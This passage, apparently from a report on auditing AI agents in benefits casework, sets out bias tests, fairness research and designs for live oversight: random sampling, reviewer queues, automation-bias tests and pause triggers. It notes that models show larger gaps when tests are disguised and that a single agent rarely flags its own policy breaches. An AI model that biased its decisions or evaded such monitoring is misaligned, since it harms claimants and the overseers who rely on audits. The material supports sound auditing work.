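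| Contribution | Cause | Breach of duty | Power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent adds a stranger's wages (step 2) | Enough for a false debt once approved; without it, $1,950 remains | Integrator: the contract required the software to reject matches without a tax number | Integrator: high, through a fixed check |
| Agent averages the wages (step 4) | Enough for a false debt once approved; without it, $2,600 remains | Agency: the law counts earnings in the fortnight earned | Agency: high, by requiring dates before the agent assigns wages |
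| Official approves unseen (step 7) | No debt without it, if a check would have led to rejection | Official: not established, because the instructions required a check but the target left one minute | Official: low in practice, despite the authority to refuse |
| Managers set the target | Not yet tested; compare results at a slower pace | Agency: yes, if its policy promises a genuine review | Managers: high |
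| Supplier provides the model | No evidence that a model update caused either error | Supplier: none found | Supplier: low, because it did not know the matching rule |

The official has the largest Shapley share but the weakest finding under the power-to-prevent criterion. The managers could have made the review work, but they have no share because the calculation did not include them.

The last two columns should always name a person or an organisation, never "the agent" or "the system". Where evidence is missing, auditors should write "not established" and say what evidence would settle the point. They should not combine the columns into a score. If they calculate Shapley shares, they should report the assumptions alongside the shares. Anyone named under breach of duty should see the entry and its evidence before publication and have a chance to reply.

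## Testing for bias that builds up over the steps

Auditors can trace the cause of every wrong debt they find and still miss that most of these debts fall on one group, such as people who asked for letters in Spanish, as Elena Ruiz did. They need to compare groups at every step, because a difference too small to notice at one step can be large by the end of a case.

### How small gaps add up

Suppose the income-review agent gets each step right for 98% of people in group A and 95% in group B, counting only cases where every earlier step was right.

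| Steps completed | Group A still right | Group B still right | B as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 92% | 81% | 0.88 |
| 8 | 85% | 66% | 0.78 |
| 25 | 60% | 28% | 0.46 |

Under the four-fifths rule in US hiring guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's is a warning of discrimination. After seven steps, Group B's rate is still 80.4% of the highest group's. It falls below 80% at the eighth step, although no single step would trigger the warning on its own.

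The four-fifths rule does not govern benefits, and its future in hiring is uncertain. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Auditors can still use four-fifths as a rough alarm level, but the result depends on what they count. If 1% of group A and 4% of group B get false debts, then 99% and 96% do not. The ratio of those two shares is 0.97, well above four-fifths, even though false debts are four times as common in group B. When errors are rare, auditors should compare the error rates directly.

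The table also assumes that group B does worse at every step. If it did worse at four steps and better by the same amount at the other four, the two groups would end up with equal results. Auditors therefore need to record both the size of each gap and which group it favours.

### Why fair steps can make an unfair case

Even if each step treats people fairly, the whole case may not. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, started from a definition called individual fairness, under which similar people must have similar chances of an outcome. For two people u and v,

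|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

where p is a person's chance of the outcome and D, from 0 to 1, measures how much the two people differ in ways that matter for the task. If D is 0, their chances must be equal.

Suppose one part of an agent refers files to fraud staff, and another part gives hardship checks to the files that remain. Ruiz and David Lee are in equal hardship. Lee's file contains conflicting employer records, so the agent refers files like his to fraud staff 50% of the time and files like hers 10% of the time. Assume that the difference between the files justifies this. The hardship part, tested alone, would check either of them 80% of the time. Their actual chances of a hardship check are

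Ruiz: (1 − 0.10) × 0.80 = 72%

Lee: (1 − 0.50) × 0.80 = 40%

Each part meets the definition of fairness on its own, but the combined system does not. Dwork and Ilvento proved that this can happen with essentially any two tasks that compete for the same people, whatever rule decides which task gets priority.

Two checks that each catch errors equally often in two groups can also catch them at unequal rates when an agency combines them. Adapting another of their examples, suppose an agency runs two independent checks for false debts. In the first group, each check has a 75% chance of catching any person's false debt. In the second, each check always catches false debts for the half of people with straightforward files, but only 50% of the time for the other half. Either check alone catches 75% in both groups. Together they catch 93.75% in the first group and 87.5% in the second, so uncaught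 false debts are twice as common in the second.

Parts that look unfair on their own can also balance out in a fair system. Dwork and Ilvento therefore conclude that testing components alone cannot show whether a system is fair.

Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, studied selection processes in which people drop out at each stage and later treatment depends on who is left. Unfairness grows gradually when a system simply repeats fair decisions, but in these pipelines it can be arbitrarily large after only two stages. In their example, a company chooses teams fairly and then promotes the best performer on each team. If it usually puts minority candidates on a team with a more qualified colleague, few of them are promoted, even though the promotion rule treats everyone on a team alike.

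A benefits agency could do the same with its reviewers. Suppose officials review the ten largest debts in each batch of 100. They would review Ruiz's $1,950 debt in a batch of small debts, but not in a batch of self-employed people who owe $10,000 each. If the agent tends to put Spanish files in batches with larger debts, Spanish speakers are less likely to get a review. An auditor who looked only at how officials chose files within each batch would miss this bias.

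### What to compare besides outcomes

Two people can both end up with no debt after very different treatment. The case log allows auditors to compare that treatment directly.

| Compare | What to measure | What outcomes alone would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents demanded | How many, and whether the person could get them | Hours spent hunting for payslips |
| Delay | Days from opening to decision, split into waiting for the agent, staff and the person | Months of worry before a review ends without a debt |
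| Tone | Length, reading level, and how certain or accusing the letter is | People who give up on a claim they would have won |
| Fraud referrals | The rate, and the evidence behind each one | An investigation that finds nothing |
| Tools used | Which records the agent searched, and how often it tried again | Less effort to find evidence in a person's favour |

Tone is the hardest of these to measure fairly. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) asked five models to explain a fixed decision in each of 80 scenarios, changing only a demographic detail such as the name. Ordinary software measured each explanation's length, sentiment, reading level and use of hedging words such as "may". Paired explanations of the same decision differed by about 30 words on average, and by two school grades in reading level.

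Those averages ignore which explanation was longer or harder to read. Suppose two letters to group A have 180 and 200 words, and the matching letters to group B have 200 and 180. The average difference is 20 words if the auditor ignores its direction and zero if not, so ignoring direction would make a model that varies its wording at random seem to discriminate. Auditors should rely on differences that keep their direction. Veldanda also calculated these and found that different groups were at a disadvantage on different measures. Instructions to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, had no significant effect on style, so an agency should not assume that one extra sentence in the prompt will fix this.

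### Splitting a gap into tools, routing and reasoning

An auditor who finds a gap needs to know where it comes from. In *DUCX*, Xu, Jin and Li (2026) distinguished three possible sources of such gaps in an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, using tools that can, for example, classify an image or outline an organ. They tested the agent with five language models in control, on two sets of real patient cases that recorded sex and age.

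Tool performance is the gap in accuracy between two groups when the agent used a particular tool:

gap for tool A = accuracy(group 1, A used) − accuracy(group 2, A used)

Routing is the difference between groups in which tool the agent uses next. For each group, the researchers counted how often one tool followed another, converted the counts to probabilities, and subtracted one group's probabilities from the other's. Reasoning covers the final written answer, including its quality as scored by another model, how much it hedges, and how often it mentions the patient's age or sex.

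Much of what the agent was doing did not show up in its overall accuracy. With one controlling model, accuracy differed by only about two percentage points between younger and older patients, but a measure that compares true and false positive rates differed by 21. The accuracy gap reached 50% when the agent had used the tool that outlines organs. On one dataset, after displaying the image, the agent went back to the classifier more often for men.

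These figures can point to possible bias, but they are weak proof of it. The agent may use a tool on harder cases in one group than in the other, so Xu and colleagues also report how often each group's cases involved the tool. If the agent seldom uses a tool, there are few cases to compare, and small samples can produce large gaps by chance. The three parts are also in different units and do not add up to the overall gap.

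The same division works for benefits.

| Part | Question for the income-review agent | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tool performance | When the agent uses the matching tool, does it find the wrong record more often for people with two surnames? | Correct the tool or require a tax number |
| Routing | From the same position, does the agent take a different next step for different groups? | Fix the order of steps in software |
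| Reasoning | Does it call the same missing payslip "not yet received" for one group and "withheld" for another? | Use approved wording |

For routing, auditors could take all cases in which the employer's record lacks an end date and see what the agent did next. These figures are invented:

| Next step | English speakers | Spanish speakers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the employer | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
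| Ask the claimant for payslips | 25% | 40% | +15 points |
| Refer to fraud staff | 5% | 10% | +5 points |

If everyone eventually produced the payslips, the two groups might have equal outcomes, but Spanish speakers would have done more of the work and faced twice as many fraud referrals.

### A matched-pair test of the whole case

In real cases, the groups may differ in ways that explain a gap. A matched pair removes this uncertainty because its two cases are identical except for one personal characteristic. For an agent, the pair has to run from step 1 to step 8:

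1. Experts choose realistic files, including part-year work, several employers and missing records, and work out the correct result for each.
2. Auditors make two versions of each file. They change the characteristic everywhere it appears, including payslips, employer records and old letters, so that the agent does not see a mismatch and treat it as suspicious.
3. They run each version separately in a copy of the system that cannot send letters or take money.
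4. Both versions get the same scripted reply to the agent's letter on the same day. Auditors then repeat the test with no reply to either.
5. They compare the results and the steps, keeping the direction of every difference.

Suppose auditors run 200 pairs in which only the name differs.

| | Name B: no false debt | Name B: false debt |
|---|---|---|
| Name A: no false debt | 160 | 20 |
| Name A: false debt | 6 | 14 |

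The 174 pairs with the same result don't show which name does worse. In the other 26, name B did worse 20 times and name A 6 times. If the name had no effect, each of these 26 pairs would be equally likely to favor either name, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Reporting that the name changed 13% of decisions would be misleading, because an agent that works partly at random will sometimes give different results for identical cases.

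The agent should not be able to tell that it is taking a test. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people who asked for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the requests in a prompt differed only in the names, the models mostly split the money equally. When the circumstances differed too, which disguised the test, the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. Both gaps are small shares of $10,000, but the test that changed only the names would have missed most of the effect. Auditors should therefore run the two versions of a case separately, among ordinary files.

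Some characteristics should change how the agent behaves. If one version of Ruiz's file asks for letters in Spanish and the other asks for English, sending the same English letter to both is the kind of failure the auditors are looking for, even though the treatment is identical. For language and disability, the auditors should check whether each person got a letter they could use. Age may change what a person is entitled to, so experts need to work out the correct result for each version separately.

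### Separating bias from random variation

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent test of this kind, but it also shows how easily such tests can go wrong. It used artificial profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, and gave each profile six names associated with White, Black or Hispanic men and women. Four models made 7,909 decisions on these profiles.

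An earlier draft compared the spread between the highest and lowest scores among the six versions of a profile with the difference between two runs of the same version, which measured random variation. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, and the researchers took this as evidence of substantial disparity.

They then proved that nearly all of it came from the comparison itself. The more random numbers anyone draws, the further apart the highest and lowest tend to be. For scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected spread is

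- two scores: 1.128σ
- six scores: 2.534σ

The ratio is about 2.25, even if the names have no effect. The problem is worse for rare yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an agent refers 10% of files to fraud staff at random. Two versions of a file will get different results 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Among six versions, at least one will differ from the rest 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶), which is 2.6 times as often.

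The solution is to compare the spread in scores across six names with the spread that random variation would produce across six runs of the same file. With the mistaken comparison, 32 of 40 sets of results seemed to show more than random variation. With the corrected comparison, 10 did, and most of those came from a model whose scores hardly varied between runs, which makes the ratio of the two spreads unreliable.

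Morla and colleagues also tested whether the same group tended to score lower across profiles. They shuffled the group labels within each profile thousands of times and checked how often chance produced average scores as far apart as the real ones. After they corrected for the number of tests, 4 of 34 combinations of model, field and instructions showed a consistent difference. All four were in hiring, and white-male-coded names scored lowest in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one of the four, the model advanced 50% of white-male-coded candidates and 65% of black-female-coded ones, a ratio of 0.77.

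These effects are small and their direction is uncertain. In a result that narrowly missed significance, black-male-coded names were lowest, by a larger margin. With only five names per group, the test cannot fully separate a group effect from the effect of particular names. Three of the four models came from Anthropic, and the other was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

A more basic limit for government casework is that every decision came from a single model call. In one set of instructions, the model imagined a panel discussion without any separate agents. In another, it could ask for more information, but it received none and decided anyway. The benchmark's finding that more agent-like instructions did not steadily increase disparity is therefore weak evidence about eight real steps, where an early request determines what evidence the agent sees later.

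If a full-case test finds a gap, auditors can use replay to find where it began. They restore the case just before a suspect step and change only the name that the step receives. If the gap appears, that step responds to the name. If it appears only when they also swap in the evidence from the other name's earlier steps, the agent created the difference before that point.

### When several agents work together

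Some agencies may use one agent to find evidence and others to question its conclusion. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, tested whether such a team's fairness follows from that of its members. Groups of three models discussed a person's details until they agreed on a prediction, such as whether the person earned more than $50,000. The table shows how much the accuracy of predictions differed between men and women for three of these groups, under two discussion formats.

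| Group | Each model alone | The group after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8, 10.9 and 11.5 points | 13.3 and 13.6 points |
| 2 | 9.5, 10.8 and 10.9 points | 7.7 and 9.2 points |
| 3 | 8.0, 10.9 and 15.8 points | 8.0 and 9.9 points |

In the first group, the discussion produced a larger gap than any member had alone, while in the second it produced a smaller one. Across all 20 groups and two datasets, discussion typically reduced the gap slightly, but on some measures the largest increases were about tenfold.

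The individual figures are uncertain. The income test used 488 people, and if about a third of them were women, three extra mistakes about women would widen the gap by nearly two percentage points. A tenfold increase can also be small if it starts from almost nothing. Madigan and colleagues' advice to test the complete system is better supported, since nobody could have predicted these results from the individual models. Their models debated one answer, but agents in a benefits case would more often hand work to one another, so bias might build up differently.

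### Hidden assumptions and conflicting directions

An agent can also make assumptions about people that look harmless one at a time. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, gender identities or political views and choose between two reasonable actions. They collected 506 everyday situations in which the characters' choices differed by group. Two other models ranked the groups in the same order in over 90% of the 306 situations they repeated.

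Over 20 situations, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online form, 40% of the time, compared with 57% for White, Black and Asian characters. The researchers point out that an agent that assumes this pattern might phone a clinic instead of booking online, or speak to a police officer instead of opening a numbered case. Each choice is reasonable, but the person ends up with fewer records to support an appeal.

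Auditors can use the atlas to decide which choices to test, such as whether the agent phones some groups and writes to others. The atlas does not measure how common such bias is, because the researchers searched for bias and rewrote situations that showed no difference. Playing a Native American character is also a different task from handling a Native American claimant's file.

Auditors should not rely on intuition to decide which differences matter. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 US adults to choose which of two situations more urgently needed a review. On repeated comparisons, participants agreed only 53% of the time. Some dismissed a difference because it matched a stereotype they believed.

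Auditors also cannot assume they know which group an agent will disadvantage. Lukk lists studies that found models favouring women and ethnic minorities, and others that found the opposite, sometimes for the same model. In Lukk's own test, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when ranking requests side by side. If an agent both decides cases and ranks them for staff, the agency should therefore test the two tasks separately.

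How people described their need had a much larger effect than their names did. Models gave less to people who had lost a job through drinking than to people who had been laid off. Many human donors would do the same, but benefit law may treat the two alike. Auditors should include such details in their test files, because a legally irrelevant remark could affect a case more than a name does.

### Missing data and proxies

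Agencies often hold a person's age, sex and preferred language but not their race, religion or disability. Auditors can ask a random sample of claimants to volunteer the missing details and keep the answers from the agent and the caseworkers. People who distrust the agency may decline, so the auditors should check whether those who answered had similar cases to those who did not.

Another option is a proxy, such as guessing ethnicity from a surname and address. Mistakes in the guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose false debts affect 4% of group A and 8% of group B, and 80% of the people whom the proxy assigns to each group really belong to it. The measured rates will be

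- assigned to A: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 8% = 4.8%
- assigned to B: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 8% = 7.2%

The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. This assumes that the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in people's cases. If the proxy misclassifies mainly people who have moved house, and they also miss letters, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

Names in matched pairs are proxies too. They also suggest social class, and Morla and colleagues found that two models treated most or all of the Hispanic names as belonging to people born abroad. A difference in results between names is evidence of unequal treatment, but it does not show which of these associations caused it.

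Broad categories can also hide the people who are worst off. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer whose job adverts reach too few women because sellers of household goods outbid it for new mothers. The employer then bids more for women in general. Its adverts now reach equal numbers of men and women, but still hardly any new mothers. The employer may not be allowed to record who is a parent. In an income review, equal error rates for men and women could similarly hide frequent errors against women who had just returned from parental leave.

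### Bias that matched pairs cannot find

Matched pairs can show whether the agent treats identical cases differently, but they cannot detect a rule that treats everyone alike and still harms one group more because its members' lives are different. Suppose 30% of people in one group and 10% in another work for only part of the year, and the agent's averaging gives all of these part-year workers false debts. The first group will get false debts three times as often, but changing the name on a file won't reveal this, because both versions have the same work history.

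Morla and colleagues therefore say that their benchmark is a screen to use before launch and cannot replace an audit of real decisions. For that audit, auditors can use the random sample of closed cases that experts have already scored, and add more cases from small groups. They should also compare the people selected for review with everyone whose records the agent searched, because a group can have an ordinary error rate per review and still be reviewed far more often than others.

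Agencies often respond to a gap by adjusting for differences between the groups, which can remove the very bias the audit is meant to find. Suppose the agent sends everyone an English letter and treats silence as agreement:

| | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the letter | 80% | 50% |
| False debts among those who reply | 2% | 2% |
| False debts among those who do not | 40% | 40% |
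| False debts overall | 9.6% | 21% |

Spanish speakers get more than twice as many false debts, but the gap disappears when auditors compare people with the same reply status. This points to the letter at step 6 and the treatment of silence at step 7 as the cause. Auditors should report the unadjusted gap first and use adjustments only to look for its cause. Otherwise, the agency could report that language makes no difference, even though the agent's letter caused many of the missing replies.

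## Checking a live system with limited reviewers

An audit describes the agent as it was when the auditors drew their sample. After that, officials have to catch new mistakes as the agent makes them, and few agencies have enough staff to read every case. DWP's reviewers each complete about 86 cases a year. At that pace, reviewing even a tenth of the income-review agent's 100,000 cases would take about 116 people. DWP's reviews include an interview, so we assume that an agency that checks only the files can review 10,000 cases a year.

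### What 10,000 reviews can catch

The share of all errors that reviewers catch is

share of errors that fall in the reviewed cases × share of those that reviewers notice

Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 cases are wrong, and reviewers notice 80% of the errors in the cases they review. If they pick 10,000 cases at random, those cases contain about 500 errors and the reviewers catch 400, or 8% of all errors. Even perfect reviewers would catch only 10%. If the reviewers instead use a risk ranking to pick 10,000 cases, and those cases contain half of all errors, they catch 40%.

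| How the agency uses 10,000 reviews | Errors in those cases | Errors caught | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 500 | 400 | 8% |
| All by risk ranking | 2,500 | 2,000 | 40% |
| 7,600 by ranking, 2,400 at random | 2,020 | 1,616 | 32% |

(The last row assumes that errors are spread evenly through the riskiest tenth.)

Some US agencies that run the food-benefit programme SNAP already rank cases this way. Digital Government Hub's *SNAP QC Data Workshop Summary* (2026) describes states at different stages, from planning a model to using one on active cases so that caseworkers can correct those cases.

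The agency catches 384 fewer errors a year by keeping 2,400 reviews random, but without them it can't estimate its error rate. If reviewers found 2,000 errors in the riskiest tenth of cases, the agency still wouldn't know whether the other 90,000 cases contained 2,500 errors or 10,000.

The ranking can also hide a group of related errors. Suppose the agent wrongly averages the wages of 3,000 people who, like Elena Ruiz, had one employer and a tidy file, and the ranking rates their files as low risk. Reviewers never open these files, so they record no errors in them, and a ranking retrained on the reviewers' results will rate such files as low risk again. A random sample of 2,400 cases would include about 72 of these files.

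DWP has this problem with Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. It estimated fraud in advances at between £0 and £60 million for 2024–25. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers, gives the range for 2021–22 as £20 million to £85 million and reports that DWP has no formal programme of random checks on advances. The two ranges overlap, so fraud may have fallen sharply or hardly at all.

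Language models could do the ranking, but they may be weakest where reviewers most need help. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested language tools on case notes from a Canadian child welfare agency. The tools could help track progress towards a family's goals, but they failed to detect cases whose course depended on a social worker's judgment. A language model doing the ranking for the income-review agent might similarly detect a missed deadline but overlook an unreasonable request for payslips.

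### The triage simulation

Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, simulated a queue of patients arriving at a hospital with five or eight beds, where agents decided who got one. The patients came in matched pairs that differed in nationality, religion, body type or a similar characteristic. Arslan counted an outcome as biased if the agents treated the two patients in a pair differently.

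In half of the 192 runs, one agent assessed the patient, allocated the bed and checked its own decision. In the other half, nine agents divided the work: four assessed patients, three allocated beds and two audited decisions. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Arslan also varied the number of beds, whether arrivals increased over time, and whether the auditors could review every decision or only one per turn.

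Splitting the work among nine agents made no measurable difference to bias. Outcomes were biased in 79 of 1,152 pairs (6.9%) with one agent and 70 of 1,152 (6.1%) with nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A separate auditor did make a difference to what came to light. The single agent flagged well under 1% of its own decisions for breaking any of five policies, such as the ban on discrimination or on citing facts absent from the file. The separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy. Their performance on the biased outcomes depended on the queue:

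| | No limit on reviews | One review per turn, first come, first served | One review per turn, riskiest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased outcomes reviewed | 100% | 65.6% | 91.7% |
| Bias caught when reviewed | 81.6% | 85.7% | about 86% |
| Bias caught overall | 81.6% | 56.2% | 79.2% |

Arslan found that overloaded auditors judged cases about as well as before but reached fewer of them. He had expected worse judgments, because research on human auditors under time pressure pointed that way. Putting the riskiest decisions first recovered most of the lost coverage without adding any reviews. These were decisions in which the agent had refused treatment or had mentioned a protected characteristic in its reasons.

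These percentages rest on few cases: 21 of 32 biased outcomes reviewed under load and 22 of 24 with the riskiest first. The improvement in coverage is statistically significant, but the improvement in bias caught overall is not. Some of the "bias" may also be random variation, since Arslan did not measure how often two identical patients were treated differently. A benefits agent that disadvantages Spanish speakers is unlikely to mention their language in its reasons, so an agency would need other signs of risk.

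### Do officials catch the agent's mistakes?

Unlike the programs that served as Arslan's auditors, officials may hurry when the queue grows. Suppose the agent proposes 40 debts a working day, and an official needs ten minutes to open the employer's record and the letter for each one. Reviewing them all takes nearly seven hours. If the agent starts proposing 80 a day, the official can leave half of them unread or spend five minutes on each. If the official spends five minutes on each, the log will still show every proposal as reviewed, and only the time spent and the records opened will show that the reviews have become less thorough.

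Officials may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion when the available evidence should lead them to reject it. Field evidence on how much this affects caseworkers is mixed. Studies that Moon and colleagues review found that some child welfare workers in Canada and the United States knew their tools' limits and overrode bad recommendations, or changed the inputs to get a different result. But in Michigan, staff had been involved in thousands of the fraud findings that the unemployment agency later overturned. Those child welfare workers may also have known the families, while the official at step 7 knows Ruiz only from a summary.

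Auditors can't tell whether staff catch an AI's mistakes just from how often staff act on its warnings. DWP reported in its letter that staff reviewed and rejected about 7,000 requests for advances that a machine learning model had flagged, which directly saved less than £5 million over three years. Auditors would also need to know how many flagged requests staff approved and how many of the 7,000 rejections were wrong.

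An agency can measure automation bias among its own officials. It creates 200 cases with invented claimants and false debts, and blocks any letters or payments from leaving the system. It mixes half of the cases into the normal approval queue with the agent's proposal attached. For the other half, officials see only the evidence and work out the debt themselves. If officials reject 55 of the 100 false debts with a proposal attached and find no debt in 80 of the 100 without one, the proposal has lowered the catch rate by 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12.5 points. Repeating the test with more time per case would show how much of the drop is due to time pressure.

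Someone outside the team that runs the agent should score this test. In 2025 a DWP director general promised MPs that analysts who did not run its machine learning systems would oversee the fairness analyses, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. But Disability News Service's *DWP forced to release report that includes 'outrageous' revelation* (2026) reports that the department admitted auditors of benefit assessment reports were on secondment from the same private companies that did the assessments.

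### A UK test of AI that selects claims for review

In November 2026 DWP was testing a model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review. This is the kind of risk ranking described above, but it looks for errors in people's claims rather than in an agent's work. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports the department's assurance that staff will make all decisions, as well as concerns about bias, transparency and stress for claimants.

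The model feeds the Targeted Case Review programme, in which staff check whether a person is getting the right amount. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that the programme has grown quickly since 2022 and will reach millions of claimants in the coming years. The paper includes interviews with 22 people who had been through a review. *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, by CPAG, a charity that campaigns against child poverty, explains that DWP already used automation and data matching to choose cases. It adds that the programme draws on especially sensitive data, which can include data about health or racial origin.

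Better selection could find the same number of incorrect claims with fewer reviews. CPAG reports that DWP has estimated that about 30% of the claims it reviews are incorrect, so about 70% of the people reviewed had claims that needed no correction. According to the department's statistics, 24% of Universal Credit claims generally contain errors. The two figures come from different exercises, and the National Audit Office called the 30% conservative, but they suggest that the old selection was not much better than picking claims at random. If a model raised the share to 50%, DWP could find 3,000 incorrect claims with 6,000 reviews instead of 10,000. The number of people reviewed unnecessarily would fall from 7,000 to 3,000.

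Critics can reply that the gain may not be shared equally, and that outsiders cannot check whether it is. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP gave no rates and replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". But a Targeted Case Review, which is not itself a fraud investigation, can uncover suspected fraud, so a model could start the process that ends in an investigation without referring any claims directly.

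Being selected for review is a burden even when a human makes the final decision. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman whose doctor had warned DWP that she was at risk of suicide. Her first review ran from August 2024 to July 2025. DWP opened another less than three months later, although it is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews. It apologised, restarted that review in March 2026 and closed it on 20 May, then opened a third on 12 November, again too soon. An independent examiner has upheld two of her complaints, and DWP has now told her that she will face no more reviews. Most of this happened before the test came to light, so it is evidence about reviews, not about the model. But it shows why a queue needs fixed rules as well as a ranking. Software that checked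 when the last review ended would have blocked both early reviews, and it could also have held the case until someone read the doctor's warning.

In a fair test, DWP would choose some claims with the model, some by the old method and some at random, without telling reviewers which were which. It could then publish the share of incorrect claims in each set for each group of claimants. This would reveal little to fraudsters about how the model chooses claims. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) reports that Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, has called on departments to be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning.

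### One-off approval and continuous oversight

Government offices usually check new technology by requiring approval for it. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. In these agencies, separate units for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity approved digital projects and could veto them. Project teams went to these units when something changed, such as when they wanted to process a new kind of data or turn a trial into a working prototype. After approval, oversight was generally not continuous.

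This approach doesn't suit an agent. If each of the 100,000 cases has 25 recorded steps, the income-review agent takes about 10,000 steps every working day, too many for any approval unit to consider one at a time. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments whose work the agent does must take on much of the daily oversight. A benefits official is more likely than a data protection officer to notice that the agent keeps asking for payslips from businesses that have closed.

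The interviews also suggest that difficulties are likely. Officials described heavy workloads and limited digital skills outside specialist units, and staff saw supervising imperfect tools as one more burden. Some project teams scaled back their plans before showing them to the compliance units. Schmitz and colleagues also warn that people who work with an agent every day may let it influence their judgment, so some central oversight should remain.

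Six interviews in one country cannot show how common these arrangements are, and all six officials had taken an AI course that Schmitz coordinated. None of this tests whether continuous oversight works better. The argument for it is mainly that an agent takes many actions and its behaviour can easily change after approval.

The benefits team could do the daily work for the income-review agent, using a screen written in the language of benefit rules. Engineers would watch for failed searches and version changes on a separate screen. A small central team would draw the random sample and have the power to pause the agent.

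### When to pause the agent

Before launch, an agency should decide what will trigger a pause, because later it will have savings targets to protect. One trigger can be the number of errors in the random sample. Suppose experts check 200 random cases a month and normally find about 10 wrong, or 5%. The agency could stop issuing new debts whenever they find 18 or more in a month. If the true rate stayed at 5%, chance alone would trigger a pause in about 1.2% of months, or about once every seven years. If the rate doubled to 10%, the rule would trigger a pause within one month about 70% of the time, and within two months more than 90% of the time.

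But the agent handles more than 8,000 cases a month, so at a 10% error rate it would get over 800 wrong before the first month's results came in. The agency also needs earlier signals. The thresholds below are examples, and each agency would have to set its own.

| Signal | Threshold | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly random sample | 18 errors in 200 cases | All new debts |
| Severe error, such as a stranger's wages on a file | The same fault in two files | Cases of that type |
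| Debts waiting for approval | More than five days' work | New proposals, until officials catch up |
| Replies to letters | 10 points below normal for a week | Reply deadlines and decisions based on silence |
| Version of the model or a tool | Any change without notice | The whole agent |

The limit on waiting debts keeps the agent from working faster than officials can check, which is how Arslan's auditors came to miss cases.

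The agency must also decide what happens to people during a pause. For an income review, it can suspend deadlines and deductions while current benefits continue, though this may delay finding some real overpayments. If the agent approves new claims, a pause could leave people without money for rent, so the agency would need caseworkers ready to take over.

### Checks after a change

Before a new version of the model or its instructions handles real cases, the agency can run it and the old version on the same 400 closed cases with known answers. Suppose the new version gets 15 cases wrong that the old one got right, and corrects only 4 of the old one's mistakes. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. The agency should also read the 15 new errors. If 11 of them involve people who worked for part of the year, it has found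 a fault it can repair before release.

When the benefit rules change, experts first have to work out the correct answers again, or the version that follows the old law will score better on the test.

Closed cases cannot include every situation the new version will encounter, so the agency should start by giving that version a small random share of new cases, perhaps 5%. The old version handles the rest, provided it still applies the law correctly. Reviewers then compare the two versions over the same weeks. If the agency switched all cases to the new version in January, it could not tell whether a rise in errors came from the new version or from an influx of claims by people whose seasonal jobs ended at Christmas.

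### Loosening review in stages

Utah offers a precedent for reducing human review in steps. The state can relax its licensing rules for a company that tests AI under a temporary agreement. Its first agreement for prescription renewals, with Doctronic, lasts 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic Final Agreement*, 2026). Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew prescriptions in that class on its own, and that about 10% of later renewals are randomly selected for a safety review.

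In October 2026, Utah let an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from a wrong choice.

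Both pilots keep checking a sample after the early stages. Counting by class of drug is also sensible, because 250 correct renewals of one medicine are weak evidence about another. But the numbers are small. If a doctor finds no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be about 3%, or about 1.2% if there are none in 250. An agency that copies this design should therefore set a maximum error rate for each stage as well as a number of cases.

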